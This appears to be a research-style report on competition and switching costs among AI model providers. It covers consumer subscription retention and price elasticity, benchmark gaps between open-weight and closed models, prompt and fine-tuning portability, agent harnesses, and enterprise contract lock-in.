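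The correlation affects where customers would go after a price rise. Since 97% of consumers don't pay for any chatbot, a plain logit predicts that almost everyone who left OpenAI would stop paying for chatbots altogether. In a model with shared taste, someone who leaves OpenAI is probably keen on AI, so they are much more likely to pay Anthropic instead.

The model can estimate weak individual preferences even though about five in six paying consumers pay OpenAI, because it can attribute that share to OpenAI's average appeal, which is the same for everyone. Morning Consult's *The Dynamics Shaping the Consumer AI Category in 2026* found that most consumers still default to ChatGPT when given a choice. But average appeal can include habit and familiarity as well as quality, so the model may treat people who never considered a rival as if they had compared the two and preferred ChatGPT.

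### How strongly consumers respond to price

Kitson reports that raising a model's price by 10% would cut demand for it by 46%, and 凤凰网 gives the corresponding elasticity as about −4.6. API buyers respond much less to price, with most estimates of their elasticity between about −0.8 and −1.8. Subscribers can only keep a plan or drop it, and can often fall back on a free version, while firms usually face higher switching costs.

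The 46% figure assumes that demand keeps falling at its initial rate throughout the price rise. In a logit-type model, where each extra dollar drives away a similar share of the remaining customers, the fall would be closer to 37%.

Price sensitivity is the hardest part of such a model to estimate because subscription prices vary so little. Nearly all the paying consumers in the Fiserv data had plans costing $30 a month or less, and the median household in Bank of America's data spent $20. Cheaper and more expensive plans, such as OpenAI's $8 plan and the $100 plans from OpenAI and Anthropic, also have different usage limits. A researcher comparing the $8 and $20 plans therefore has to separate the effect of price on subscribers' choices from the effect of the limits. This makes the elasticity estimate less certain than the retention figures, which the researchers could count directly.

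The supply side of models like this one usually assumes that each provider sets the price that maximises its current profit, given its rivals' prices. Under that assumption, an elasticity of −4.6 implies a margin of about 22%, so a provider would earn $4.35 on a $20 subscription that costs $15.65 to run. If providers are instead keeping prices low to attract users, their real margins could be much smaller or negative. Brian LeBlanc, an economist at PNC, expects providers to keep their free versions for now because they are competing for market share, and wonders whether they will raise prices later.

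Google cut the price of its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). If the estimated elasticity of −4.6 held at every price, the cut would multiply the plan's subscribers almost ninefold. If the elasticity were −4.6 at $20 and a dollar had the same percentage effect on subscriptions at every price, the number would only double. Google's subscriber numbers could help show which prediction is closer, though rivals' price cuts would complicate the comparison.

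Egan and colleagues expect competition to limit providers' pricing power and leave consumers with a large share of the benefit from AI, unless a provider achieves a quality rivals cannot match. They base this forecast on the leading models having converged in capability up to April 2026, when their data end.

### Does low retention mean low switching costs?

The researchers treat low retention as one sign of weak differentiation and low switching costs, but a retention rate doesn't show whether the customers who left moved to a rival. Suppose 45 of a provider's 100 new customers remain after a year, a retention rate of 45%. If 40 of the 55 who left now pay a rival, the diversion ratio to rivals is 73%. If only 15 do and the other 40 have stopped paying for AI, it is 27%.

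Many people probably stop paying because they can still use the free version of the same chatbot. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) used online choice experiments to estimate how much US adults would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the median was $11.40 and the mean was $124.50. The median person therefore valued a month of access to all chatbots, free and paid, at less than the price of a $20 subscription. The much higher mean suggests that a small group values chatbots very highly, and those people are the most likely to keep paying.

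The timing of subscriber losses also weakens the link to switching costs. Someone who cancels after one month has hardly any saved conversations to lose and few habits to change, so early cancellations are weak evidence of how hard it would be for a two-year subscriber to switch.

Switching around new releases is stronger evidence. Most subscriptions cost about the same, so someone who moves from one $20 chatbot to another saves nothing and must expect the better model to be worth the trouble of moving. Switching costs are low for these customers. Those who stay may face higher switching costs or see no difference between the models.

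PNC, which described AI subscriptions as "getting stickier," put their average length at seven months. The Fiserv figures imply much the same average. If we interpolate between the points in the table, a new OpenAI subscriber pays for about 7.4 of the first twelve months, and a new Anthropic subscriber for about 5.8. An average of seven months is compatible with more than half of subscribers leaving within a year.

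PNC's term "stickier" also implies a change over time, but the yearly retention rates don't show whether it has happened. The average subscription length can rise simply because the market is older, since a subscription that began six months ago cannot yet have lasted a year. The best check would be whether people who first subscribed in later months left more slowly than those who subscribed earlier.

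### Memory and personal data

Users have something to lose by leaving a chatbot that remembers their earlier conversations or can read their email. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports that Google began rolling out Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search, at the start of 2026. A rival can match the quality of Gemini's answers without having access to the user's email.

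The yearly retention figures cannot yet show whether this works. Customers who had completed a full year by April 2026 subscribed by April 2025, well before Google introduced the feature. Google's last place in the table is therefore not evidence that personal data fail to keep customers.

The losses in the table could also slow without any effect from memory, because the subscribers most likely to leave go first, so the slowdown isn't evidence that memory is already locking people in. Suppose half of a chatbot's new subscribers are casual users, of whom 40% leave each month, and half are committed users, of whom 3% leave. Overall, 21.5% leave in the first month, but only 5% of those remaining leave in the seventh, because most of the casual users have gone by then, even though switching has become no harder for anyone. To detect an effect from memory, an analyst would need to compare similar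 people with the feature on and off, or compare departures before and after a provider introduced it.

Employers may also create consumer habits. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise Gives AI Models a Path to Consumer Loyalty* reports that 78% of workers whose employer provides an AI tool also use it outside work. Some may choose the same chatbot at home because they already know how to use it, while others may just be using a licence their employer pays for.

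Data portability could make switching easier. EU data protection law lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a service in a machine-readable form and pass it to another. Under regulators' guidance, this right excludes what the service has inferred from that data. A user could therefore take their own messages to a new chatbot, but might not have the same right to the notes the old one compiled about their preferences. The new chatbot's provider has no duty to accept the file, and only Google can offer a connection to a Gmail account, on terms it sets.

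## Controlled tests of swapping one model for another

A controlled test measures functional substitutability directly, so it can help show whether customers stayed with a model because a rival's answers were worse or because moving was too much trouble. Usage and payment records can't separate these reasons. If the tester also records the hours spent adapting the software, the test gives part of the switching cost.

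### How far open-weight models trail the closed leaders

Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model was 3 points on the old version of the index and 12 on the new one, released in October 2026. The new version adds harder tests and keeps the questions or answers private for 60% of the index, so developers have less chance to train on them.

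| Test | Leading closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole index | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 |
| Expert questions (HLE-Diamond) | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 37% |
| Scientific research tasks (Terminal-Bench-Science) | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 34% |
| Research-level physics (CritPt v2) | GPT-6 Astra, 72% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 45% |
| Code changes fit to merge (FrontierCode 2.0) | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28% |
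| Hard command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | Below 67% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, beat every closed model on the command-line tasks and was 31 points behind on the expert questions. Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights when these results came out, and the best downloadable models scored 32. A buyer who wanted to run its own model therefore faced a gap of 26 points until 4 November, when the weights became public.

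The gap can also be measured in time. For each major open-weight release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights came out, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, was 175 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months in early 2026. The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 for reasoning about furniture assembly.

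Public tests may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *how far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost half. But private testers often access open-weight models through outside hosts, whose versions may perform worse than the developer's own, which would exaggerate the gap.

The retailer needs ten weeks to check a new model. If Kimi's 64-day lag is typical, an open-weight model could match today's best closed model before the retailer had finished moving to the closed one.

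The effort setting matters as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is about twice the gap between the leading open and closed models. With both at maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within 4 points of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost.

### What people prefer when they can't see the names

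Benchmarks mostly check whether answers are correct, while much everyday use of chatbots has no correct answer. Arena, a public website formerly called LMArena, shows visitors two replies to their request, hides which models wrote them and asks which is better. Arena (2026) had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models for its text ranking by 22 November. It turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale from chess, where a model rated d points above another should win a share of

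1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the votes that pick a winner.

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 points for everyday chat and the open-weight Kimi K3 at 1,488. This 39-point lead implies that voters would prefer the Google model about 56% of the time. For web page design, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 141 points, which implies a 69% preference rate. In everyday chat, Fable 5.2 tied Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that costs over a third less per token.

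*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) estimates a demand model from 85,257 of these comparisons from 2024 and 2025. Arena picks the two models at random, so no model gets an easier set of requests than another. The demand model relates each vote to the capabilities of the two AI models, such as their benchmark scores, and to the style of their replies, such as length, tone, tables and reading difficulty. The weight on each feature can vary with the voter and the content of the request.

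For every kind of request, voters preferred models with higher scores on knowledge tests. Higher coding scores made replies more appealing in maths and coding, but less appealing for at least half of the requests in writing, casual conversation and information-seeking. Complex language made technical answers more appealing and usually made practical advice less appealing.

Caoui also estimated how much the newer models raised the value users got from AI between July 2024 and July 2025. In coding, 71% of the gain came from better capabilities. In practical guidance, 44 to 47% of the gain came from tone, readability and formatting. Models therefore seem to differ mostly in capability when used for coding, but also in style when used for advice.

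Arena's visitors are more technical than most users, and their conversations averaged only 1.3 turns. They also pay nothing and have no switching costs. Their votes can show that two models are functional substitutes in short chats, but not how many people would change models to save $5 a month.

### Equal averages, different strengths

Two models could each resolve 800 of 1,000 customer queries, with model A resolving 450 of the 500 parcel queries and 350 of the 500 complaints, and model B the reverse. A shop that gets only parcel queries would see its resolution rate fall from 90% to 70% if it switched from A to B. A firm that gets both and sends each type of query to the model that handles it better would resolve 90% overall, so it would want both models.

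Real models also have different strengths. Six models each led at least one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. To judge whether one model can replace another, a buyer needs scores for each kind of work, weighted by how often that work comes up.

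### Why a prompt for one model can fail on another

A prompt that a firm has used for a year consists partly of sentences added to prevent mistakes the model had made. Another model makes different mistakes, so some of those sentences do nothing and others cause new errors.

Replacement models often have trouble producing replies in the required format. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The system needs every reply in XML, a structured text format that other software can read. Verint rejected two open-weight models from OpenAI because they could not produce XML consistently. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but adding examples of correct output to the prompt fixed it.

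Models also differ in how often they reply that they don't know the answer. With the same prompt, Claude 3 Haiku did so on 11.7% of Verint's own test questions and 5.5% of questions from a public test, while the newer Claude 4.5 Haiku did so on 4.3% and 8.0%.

Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, also depend on tool calls. These are commands in an exact syntax that tell software to do something, such as edit a file. In one test in *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Kimi K3 designed a repair to a payment system, then sent the same incomplete edit command four times. The software stopped the run before the model had written any code.

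Sometimes a request fails regardless of its prompt because a newer model rejects a setting that the old one accepted, such as the name of the limit on reply length. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied thousands of changes that programmers made to public software as AI developers retired models, and 7.5% of the descriptions of those changes mentioned such settings.

### Moving the prompt, then tuning it again

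Verint's prompt worked surprisingly well on some other models. With only the format examples added, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the company's questions was an estimated 9.8 percentage points higher than the old model's, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 16.2. With the prompt unchanged, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 4.9 points higher than the old model, while the smaller Nova Micro scored 9.3 points lower.

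The team then tried three ways to improve the prompt for Nova 2 Lite, but none produced a prompt that was clearly better than the original. Amazon's automated tool produced one that scored 2.5 points higher on the company's questions but 3.3 points lower on the public test. A search program called MIPROv2 raised the score on the company's questions by up to 8 points, partly because the model declined to answer more often, but gave no gain on the public test. Rewriting the prompt by hand, following Amazon's advice, gave small improvements that could have been due to chance.

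This is encouraging for firms that want to switch, but Claude 3 Haiku was an old model by then, and better models may have made up for any loss in performance from the mismatched prompt. Verint also tested only models that had passed its checks on privacy, licensing, hosting cost and regional availability, which ruled out many others. It replaced one model with two, because Qwen3-32B couldn't process files and Nova 2 Lite wasn't available in every region.

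Prompts that a program has tuned heavily for one model transfer less reliably to other models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers tuned prompts for seven models on chess puzzles and ran each prompt unchanged on the others. The prompt tuned for Jev improved all seven other models. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite gave Flash Lite the largest gain of all but made five other models worse.

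*No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found a milder version of the same effect. Prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 for five reasoning tasks usually still helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1, though by less, and in a few cases they did worse than the untuned prompt. In *APO-DD* (2026), where the task was to sort mixed-up group chats into separate conversations, some prompts tuned for a small Qwen model also did worse than the starting prompt on one of Google's Gemma models.

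Shortening a prompt can also make it work less well on other models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts that contain worked examples down to the least that each model needed. Prompts shortened for Gemma 2 9B scored 96.7% on average on five other models, and those for Mistral Small scored 88.8%. The prompts transferred less well when the researchers shortened them further. A firm that trims its prompt to save tokens may therefore remove text that its next model would need.

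### Upgrading to the same developer's next model

Comparing models from one developer avoids some of these problems but not all. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times per question for each model, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as clearly better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

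| Test | GPT-5.4 to 5.5: average | Questions better / worse | GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol: average | Questions better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% / 5.0% | +1.4 points | 7.6% / 4.4% |
| Olympiad maths | +7.3 points | 17.0% / 6.0% | −4.1 points | 9.0% / 15.0% |
| Instruction following | +1.9 points | 11.3% / 8.3% | −3.9 points | 6.7% / 13.3% |

Every upgrade made performance clearly worse on some questions, even when the average score rose. When Xu and Wu shuffled the answers between the two models 1,000 times, the same rules flagged almost no changes, so the original changes were not random variation. However, they chose tests with many questions that the models got right on some attempts and wrong on others, so the share of questions that change would probably be smaller for routine work that both versions nearly always get right.

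On the last upgrade, instruction following fell 3.9 points under strict scoring but only 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small differences in format, so almost all of the drop came from format. A person reading the answers might notice no change, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often.

Kim measured the effort in lines of code. Software that only sends prompts to a model needed a median of 6 new lines, compared with 63 for agents and 155 for software that also searches a store of documents. Only 8% of the migrations that named a new model moved to another developer, so these figures mostly describe upgrades. They also leave out testing. Only 4.5% of the migration descriptions mentioned a test suite and 8% mentioned a change to the prompt, so many of these programmers may have changed the model's name without checking the new model's answers.

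### What a firm keeps when it has fine-tuned a model

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of a particular job. The retailer might use 20,000 of its best customer-service replies. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

If the retailer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's API, it can use the tuned model but usually can't download the weights, because they would reveal the underlying model too. When the developer retires the underlying model, it normally retires the tuned version as well. Kim found that moving a fine-tuned application took a median of 693 new lines in 14 files, over a hundred times as many lines as for software that only sends prompts. The sample had only 62 fine-tuned applications, and some of the changes were not genuine migrations, but the more complex applications in a smaller, hand-checked group still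 needed hundreds of lines.

With an open-weight model, the retailer can train an adapter, a small file of corrections that sits on top of the original weights. In the common method, called LoRA, the model's software adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to a large table W:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the adapter needs about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The retailer can take the adapter file to any host that runs the same model and accepts adapters. The retailer can't use the adapter on a different model, because that model's tables may be another size, and their numbers mean something else even if the size matches.

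Soft prompts have the same limitation. These are lists of numbers, learned in training, that replace written instructions. *Don't Start Over* (2026) proposes training a small translator to convert soft prompts for the new model, which avoids retraining each prompt but still requires examples of the task.

| What the firm has | Same open-weight model, new host | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Keep | Keep, perhaps in a new format |
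| Test questions and pass standard | Keep | Keep |
| Written prompt | Keep and retest | Test, then rewrite where needed |
| Adapter for an open-weight model | Keep, if the host accepts it | Train again |
| Weights tuned through a closed API | Not available | Train again |

A firm can also carry over a model's behaviour by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The retailer could fine-tune a replacement on its current model's best replies. But the terms of the leading closed developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have generally barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models. Whether the retailer's customer-service model competes with a general-purpose one depends on the wording of the terms and how the developer interprets them. Replies written by the retailer's own staff don't raise this problem, which is a good reason to keep them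 separate from the model's.

Some open-weight licences have had similar limits. Meta's Llama 3 licence barred people from using the model's outputs to improve other language models. The Llama 3.1 licence allowed this if the new model's name began with "Llama".

### How much of an agent's performance belongs to the harness

An agent needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs its steps. Li and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses that work with any model, and also tested Claude and GPT in their developers' own harnesses. The table shows the share of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that each of two models completed.

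| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57% | 49% |
| openJiuwen | 41% | 54% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 35% | 52% |
| PI | 30% | 60% |
| Developer's own | 49% (Claude Code) | 56% (Codex) |

Claude led GPT by 8 points in OpenHands and trailed it by 30 in PI. With 63 tasks and one scored run of each, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of about 17 points, so Claude's lead in OpenHands could be chance, but GPT's lead in PI almost certainly isn't.

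*MedicalHarness* (2026) separates the effect of the model, the effect of the harness, the interaction between them and the variation between repeated runs. Across OpenHands and PI, GPT averaged 11.1 points more than Claude, and OpenHands averaged 7.9 points more than PI. If these two effects simply added up, Claude would have scored 47.6% in OpenHands. It scored 57.1%, and the extra 9.5 points reflect how well that particular model and harness work together, plus any contribution from chance.

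Some of the interaction between model and harness comes from how each harness handles errors. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so a command that never finishes leaves the agent waiting. GPT usually sets its own limits and did well in PI. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failed actions. It ended 55 runs this way, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command with its content missing.

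The harness can determine whether models look interchangeable. On TUA-Bench, a set of 120 general terminal tasks, five models scored within 4 points of one another in the openJiuwen harness, but their scores spread over 15 points in OpenHands.

The choice of harness also changes the cost. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per attempted Terminal-Bench task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, or $7.73 and $38 per completed task after dividing by the success rates. Claude in PI cost $67 per completed task. A buyer who compared the models only in PI would conclude that Claude was almost nine times as expensive, although much of that difference comes from an unsuitable harness.

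Other studies disagree about how much the harness affects results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a software-engineering test in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models. But *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on AI research tasks in three harness settings and found the same ranking each time. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which scores differed by at most 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model, but by up to 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness.

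Several differences between the studies may explain this. *Beyond Final Scores* reported both the best and the average of three runs. The harness hardly changed the best score but changed the average more, especially for Kimi, so a test that counts one run per task will show a larger effect than one that counts the best of three. Model strength matters too. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses, and in a separate set of tasks with images and other media, lower-scoring models tended to depend more on the harness. A firm that moves from a frontier model to a cheaper one should therefore expect the harness to matter more.

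### A swap test that a deployer can run

The retailer can measure its own switching cost in five steps.

1. Fix the test set. Staff draw a few thousand recent queries in the same proportions as real traffic, and write down what counts as resolved before they see any new replies. They set most of the queries aside for the final test and use the rest for tuning.
2. Swap the model and change nothing else, except settings without which the request fails. Staff sort the failures into wrong answers, unreadable formats, refusals and failed tool calls. Casey and colleagues dropped any model that couldn't produce the required format before they spent time checking its answers.
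3. Adapt the prompt and harness for a fixed time, such as two weeks, and record the hours. Fixing failures one by one can overwrite instructions that other queries depend on, a problem that the method in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) tries to avoid by also recording what already works. The current model should get the same two weeks, or the rival may seem better only because it had more attention.
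4. Retest both models on the queries that staff set aside.
5. Compare the cost per completed task, including the cost of people who handle the failures.

If another AI model grades the replies, staff should check a sample by hand. Verint's best automated grader accepted 90.5% of correct answers to the company's questions, but also 37.5% of wrong ones. With those error rates, a 1-point rise in a model's true success rate raises its measured rate by only 0.53 points (0.905 − 0.375). Dividing the measured difference by 0.53 corrects for this but nearly doubles the margin of error.

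In an invented example, a retailer tests a rival model on 4,000 queries. The retailer's current model still resolves 80% of queries after two more weeks of work on the prompt.

| | Present model | Rival, prompt unchanged | Rival, after two weeks' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries resolved | 3,200 (80%) | 2,960 (74%) | 3,260 (81.5%) |
| Cost of one attempt | 3.3 cents | 2.6 cents | 2.8 cents |
| Model cost per completed task | 4.1 cents | 3.5 cents | 3.4 cents |
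| Cost per query if a human takes each failure at $4 | 83.3 cents | $1.07 | 76.8 cents |

With the unchanged prompt, the rival has a lower model cost per completed task, but the retailer would spend about $233,000 a month more overall because people would have to handle the extra failures. After two weeks' work, the rival saves 6.5 cents a query, or $65,000 a month, of which only $5,000 comes from cheaper tokens.

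Staff recorded 400 hours of adaptation and testing, which cost $32,000 at $80 an hour. The retailer had budgeted $48,000 for this work in its $96,000 estimate for leaving its supplier, so the estimate falls to $80,000. With savings of $65,000 a month, the retailer would recover that cost in just over five weeks.

That figure is uncertain because the rival's lead is small. Suppose the two models had different outcomes on 480 of the 4,000 queries, and the rival alone resolved 270 of these while the current model alone resolved 210. The rival's lead would be 1.5 points, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points. The switch would pay for itself in nearly four months at the low end of that range and in about three weeks at the high end. If the models were really equally good, it would take sixteen months.

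The retailer could reduce this uncertainty by sending 5% of its live conversations to the rival model for a month. Those 50,000 queries would cut the margin of error to about 0.4 points.

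## Lock-in through software, contracts and data, and what happens when access ends

The retailer's swap test measured the cost of rewriting prompts and checking answers, which made up half of the retailer's $96,000 estimate for leaving its supplier. The other half was for retraining staff, re-integration, security approvals, contract penalties and lost data. For a firm that runs agents inside its supplier's own software, these other costs can be much larger than the cost of rewriting prompts and checking answers.

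### Agent tools, stored state and search indexes

OpenAI's Agents SDK and Responses API, and Anthropic's Claude Platform and Agent Skills, give customers ready-made parts for building agents. Software written around one developer's parts usually needs rewriting before it can run on another's. In *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026) compares this to Oracle's databases. Any database could run SQL, the standard query language, but Oracle also offered PL/SQL, which only its own databases could run. Companies wrote decades of business rules in PL/SQL and had to rewrite them if they wanted to leave Oracle.

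How hard these tools are to replace depends on what a firm has built with them. In VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, 52 of the 75 firms (69%) that used OpenAI's agent tools named them as their main platform for running agents, compared with 17 of the 45 (38%) that used Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). A firm that uses Claude but builds its agents elsewhere can probably replace Claude more easily than one that has built on Anthropic's platform.

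Agents also accumulate stored state, such as conversation histories, uploaded files and notes about each shopper. Some APIs let a business keep all this on the developer's servers and send only a reference number with the next message. If the retailer did this, it would have to export the histories before leaving or serve returning shoppers with no record of their past conversations. It would lose very little if it had saved its own copy of each message.

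Search indexes create a less obvious tie. To find the right page of a manual, the retailer's software turns each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the embeddings closest to that of the shopper's question. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so a firm that changes its embedding model has to process every document again. This is often cheap. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, processing a billion tokens would cost $100. The firm can also change the model that writes the answers without changing its embedding model.

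Dependence on an embedding model matters much more if access ends suddenly. Without the old model, the software can't turn new questions into lists of numbers comparable to those in the index, so the index stops working until the firm rebuilds it. Replacing the embedding model may therefore add almost nothing to the cost of a planned move, but losing it without warning may cause the first failure. A firm that uses an open-weight embedding model avoids this problem because it can keep running the model itself.

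Prompt caching mostly discourages switching models in the middle of a task. Suppose a coding agent has built up a history of 200,000 tokens. At Google's current prices, rereading it costs about 4 cents if Google has cached it and 80 cents if not. A rival model has no cached copy, so switching to it mid-task costs most of a dollar before it does any work. Between tasks there is no cached history to lose, so caching hardly affects a firm that moves all its work for good, but it limits how much a router can save by switching to the cheapest model for each request.

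### Approvals, clouds and committed spending

A new supplier often has to pass security and legal checks before it can handle customers' data. Firms can shorten this step by buying through a cloud they have already approved, which is more attractive if model purchases count towards a spending commitment they have made there. But this ties them to the models that cloud offers. The tie may be loosening, since about 80% of the large firms surveyed by Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, were comfortable with developers hosting models directly, up from about 40% in March 2024.

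Large customers also sign contracts directly with developers, promising to spend millions of dollars a year in exchange for a discount. Suppose the retailer has promised $360,000 and must pay for any shortfall. If it moves $5,000 of work a month to a rival that charges $3,000, its total spending rises by $3,000 a month, because it still owes the developer the $5,000. A rival's price cut will have little effect on such a customer until the contract comes up for renewal or the customer's usage outgrows the commitment, so the customer would look insensitive to price in daily usage records.

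Suppliers differ in how they treat customers who have used up their commitment. Michael Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch* (2026) summarises reporting by The Information based on managers at three software firms that buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's discount of about 15% ends as soon as the customer reaches its contract limit, and the customer then has to negotiate a new agreement or pay more. OpenAI allows the rest of the calendar month and one further month for negotiations before it returns to list prices. Amazon, Microsoft and Google typically continue cloud discounts above the commitment until the agreement ends.

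Losing a 15% discount raises the price by about 18%, since 1 / 0.85 is 1.18. Anthropic told a business partner that its gross margin was around 75%. If that is close to its margin on each additional token, the critical loss for an 18% rise is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.75), or about 19%, so ending the discount raises profit unless customers move more than that share of the affected work.

The cap could also give researchers price variation, which is scarce for closed models. They could compare how much work firms move to rivals just after reaching Anthropic's cap with how much similar firms move under contracts whose discounts continue. The comparison would need care because firms that reach the cap early are those whose use grew faster than they expected, and many will sign a new contract instead of paying the higher price.

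Some large buyers do switch providers. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review and spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, bought most of its AI from Anthropic in the spring of 2026 and from OpenAI by the autumn. OpenAI had been offering bigger discounts, including 50% off new models bought through intermediaries such as OpenRouter. CodeRabbit probably finds switching easier than most buyers do, though, because its business is checking the quality of code.

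### What shared interfaces loosen

Many hosts and routers accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so a customer can often change models by editing the model name and the address. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024, similarly standardizes how agents connect to tools and data. Without a standard, a firm that wants three AI applications to reach ten tools may have to write 30 connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool needs to support the protocol once, for a total of 13 implementations.

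Neither standard makes a model behave like the one it replaces. MCP gives every model the same list of tools, but models still differ in how well they use them. Routers don't make models behave alike either. Tetrate sells a router that can choose the model for each request, and its co-founder Varun Talwar says some customers no longer care which model they get. But according to *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), those customers start with one team and make automatic choice the default only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen. The router's vendor also sees the customer's data, so it may need a separate security approval.

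| Tie | What leaving requires | What loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| Request format | Rewriting the code that calls the model | A router, or a host that accepts the same format |
| Connections to tools and data | New connectors | MCP |
| Prompts and agent behaviour | Tuning and testing again | A test set the firm already has |
| Stored conversations | Exporting them or doing without | The firm's own copy |
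| Search index | Processing every document again | An open-weight embedding model |
| Security approval | A new review | Buying through an approved cloud, which strengthens the tie to that cloud |
| Committed spending | Paying for the shortfall or waiting for renewal | Shorter contracts |

Shared interfaces therefore help most with simple applications, where connecting to the model is a large part of the work, and less with agents, where most of the time goes into testing and repair.

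### How many models firms say they use

A chart in Messer's October 2026 Fortune article shows the share of enterprises running three or more AI model families rising from 68% to 81%. Wang and colleagues at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported the same figures in their January 2026 survey of 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The firm invests in OpenAI, and it warns that the sample was not random and may over-represent companies that are ahead in using AI.

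The 81% figure counts model families "in testing or production," a looser standard than "running," so it includes a company with one model in its products and two on trial. Counting tests makes a large difference in the same survey, where 44% of companies used Anthropic's models in production and over 63% used them in testing or production. The 13-point rise is also less certain than it looks, because with 100 respondents in each year its margin of error would be about 12 points even if the samples had been random.

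A Harris Poll of 600 chief information officers for the software company Dataiku also produced an 81% figure, but that is the share who expected to rely on two or more model providers in 2026. Dataiku has an interest in this result because it sells AI software to companies like theirs and uses the figure to argue that they need to keep evaluating and switching models.

A more academic survey, *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025), found almost the same share. In it, 80.4% of organisations using generative AI used tools powered by more than one foundation model, and 38.4% used four or more. The researchers recruited 323 people in May 2025 through the mailing list of a Harvard institute that studies digital technology. Only 0.5% of those invited took part, and they were probably keener on AI than most. Three of the four researchers work at the consultancy Charles River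 Associates and have advised technology firms on competition cases, including Microsoft on investigations into its partnership with OpenAI. The fourth, Chiara Farronato of Harvard, joined an Anthropic advisory council after the survey.

Asoni and colleagues interpret the use of several models as a hedge against lock-in, an interpretation that would help a company under investigation for concentrating the market. The survey gives little support for this because it counts tools used anywhere in the organisation. An office may use both ChatGPT and Claude because its staff have different preferences, without having prepared to replace either.

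Executives' own explanations support this. In IBM's *Limited Control and Rising Dependencies Leave Enterprises Exposed* (2026), a survey of 1,000 senior executives, 73% described their AI systems as intentionally multi-vendor. But the main reasons were that business units had made their own decisions and that different countries needed different suppliers, each cited by 69%. Firms also run several agent platforms at once, with a median of three in VentureBeat's research. In *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, Plumb (2026) attributes this partly to fear of lock-in and partly to distrust of vendors' security controls.

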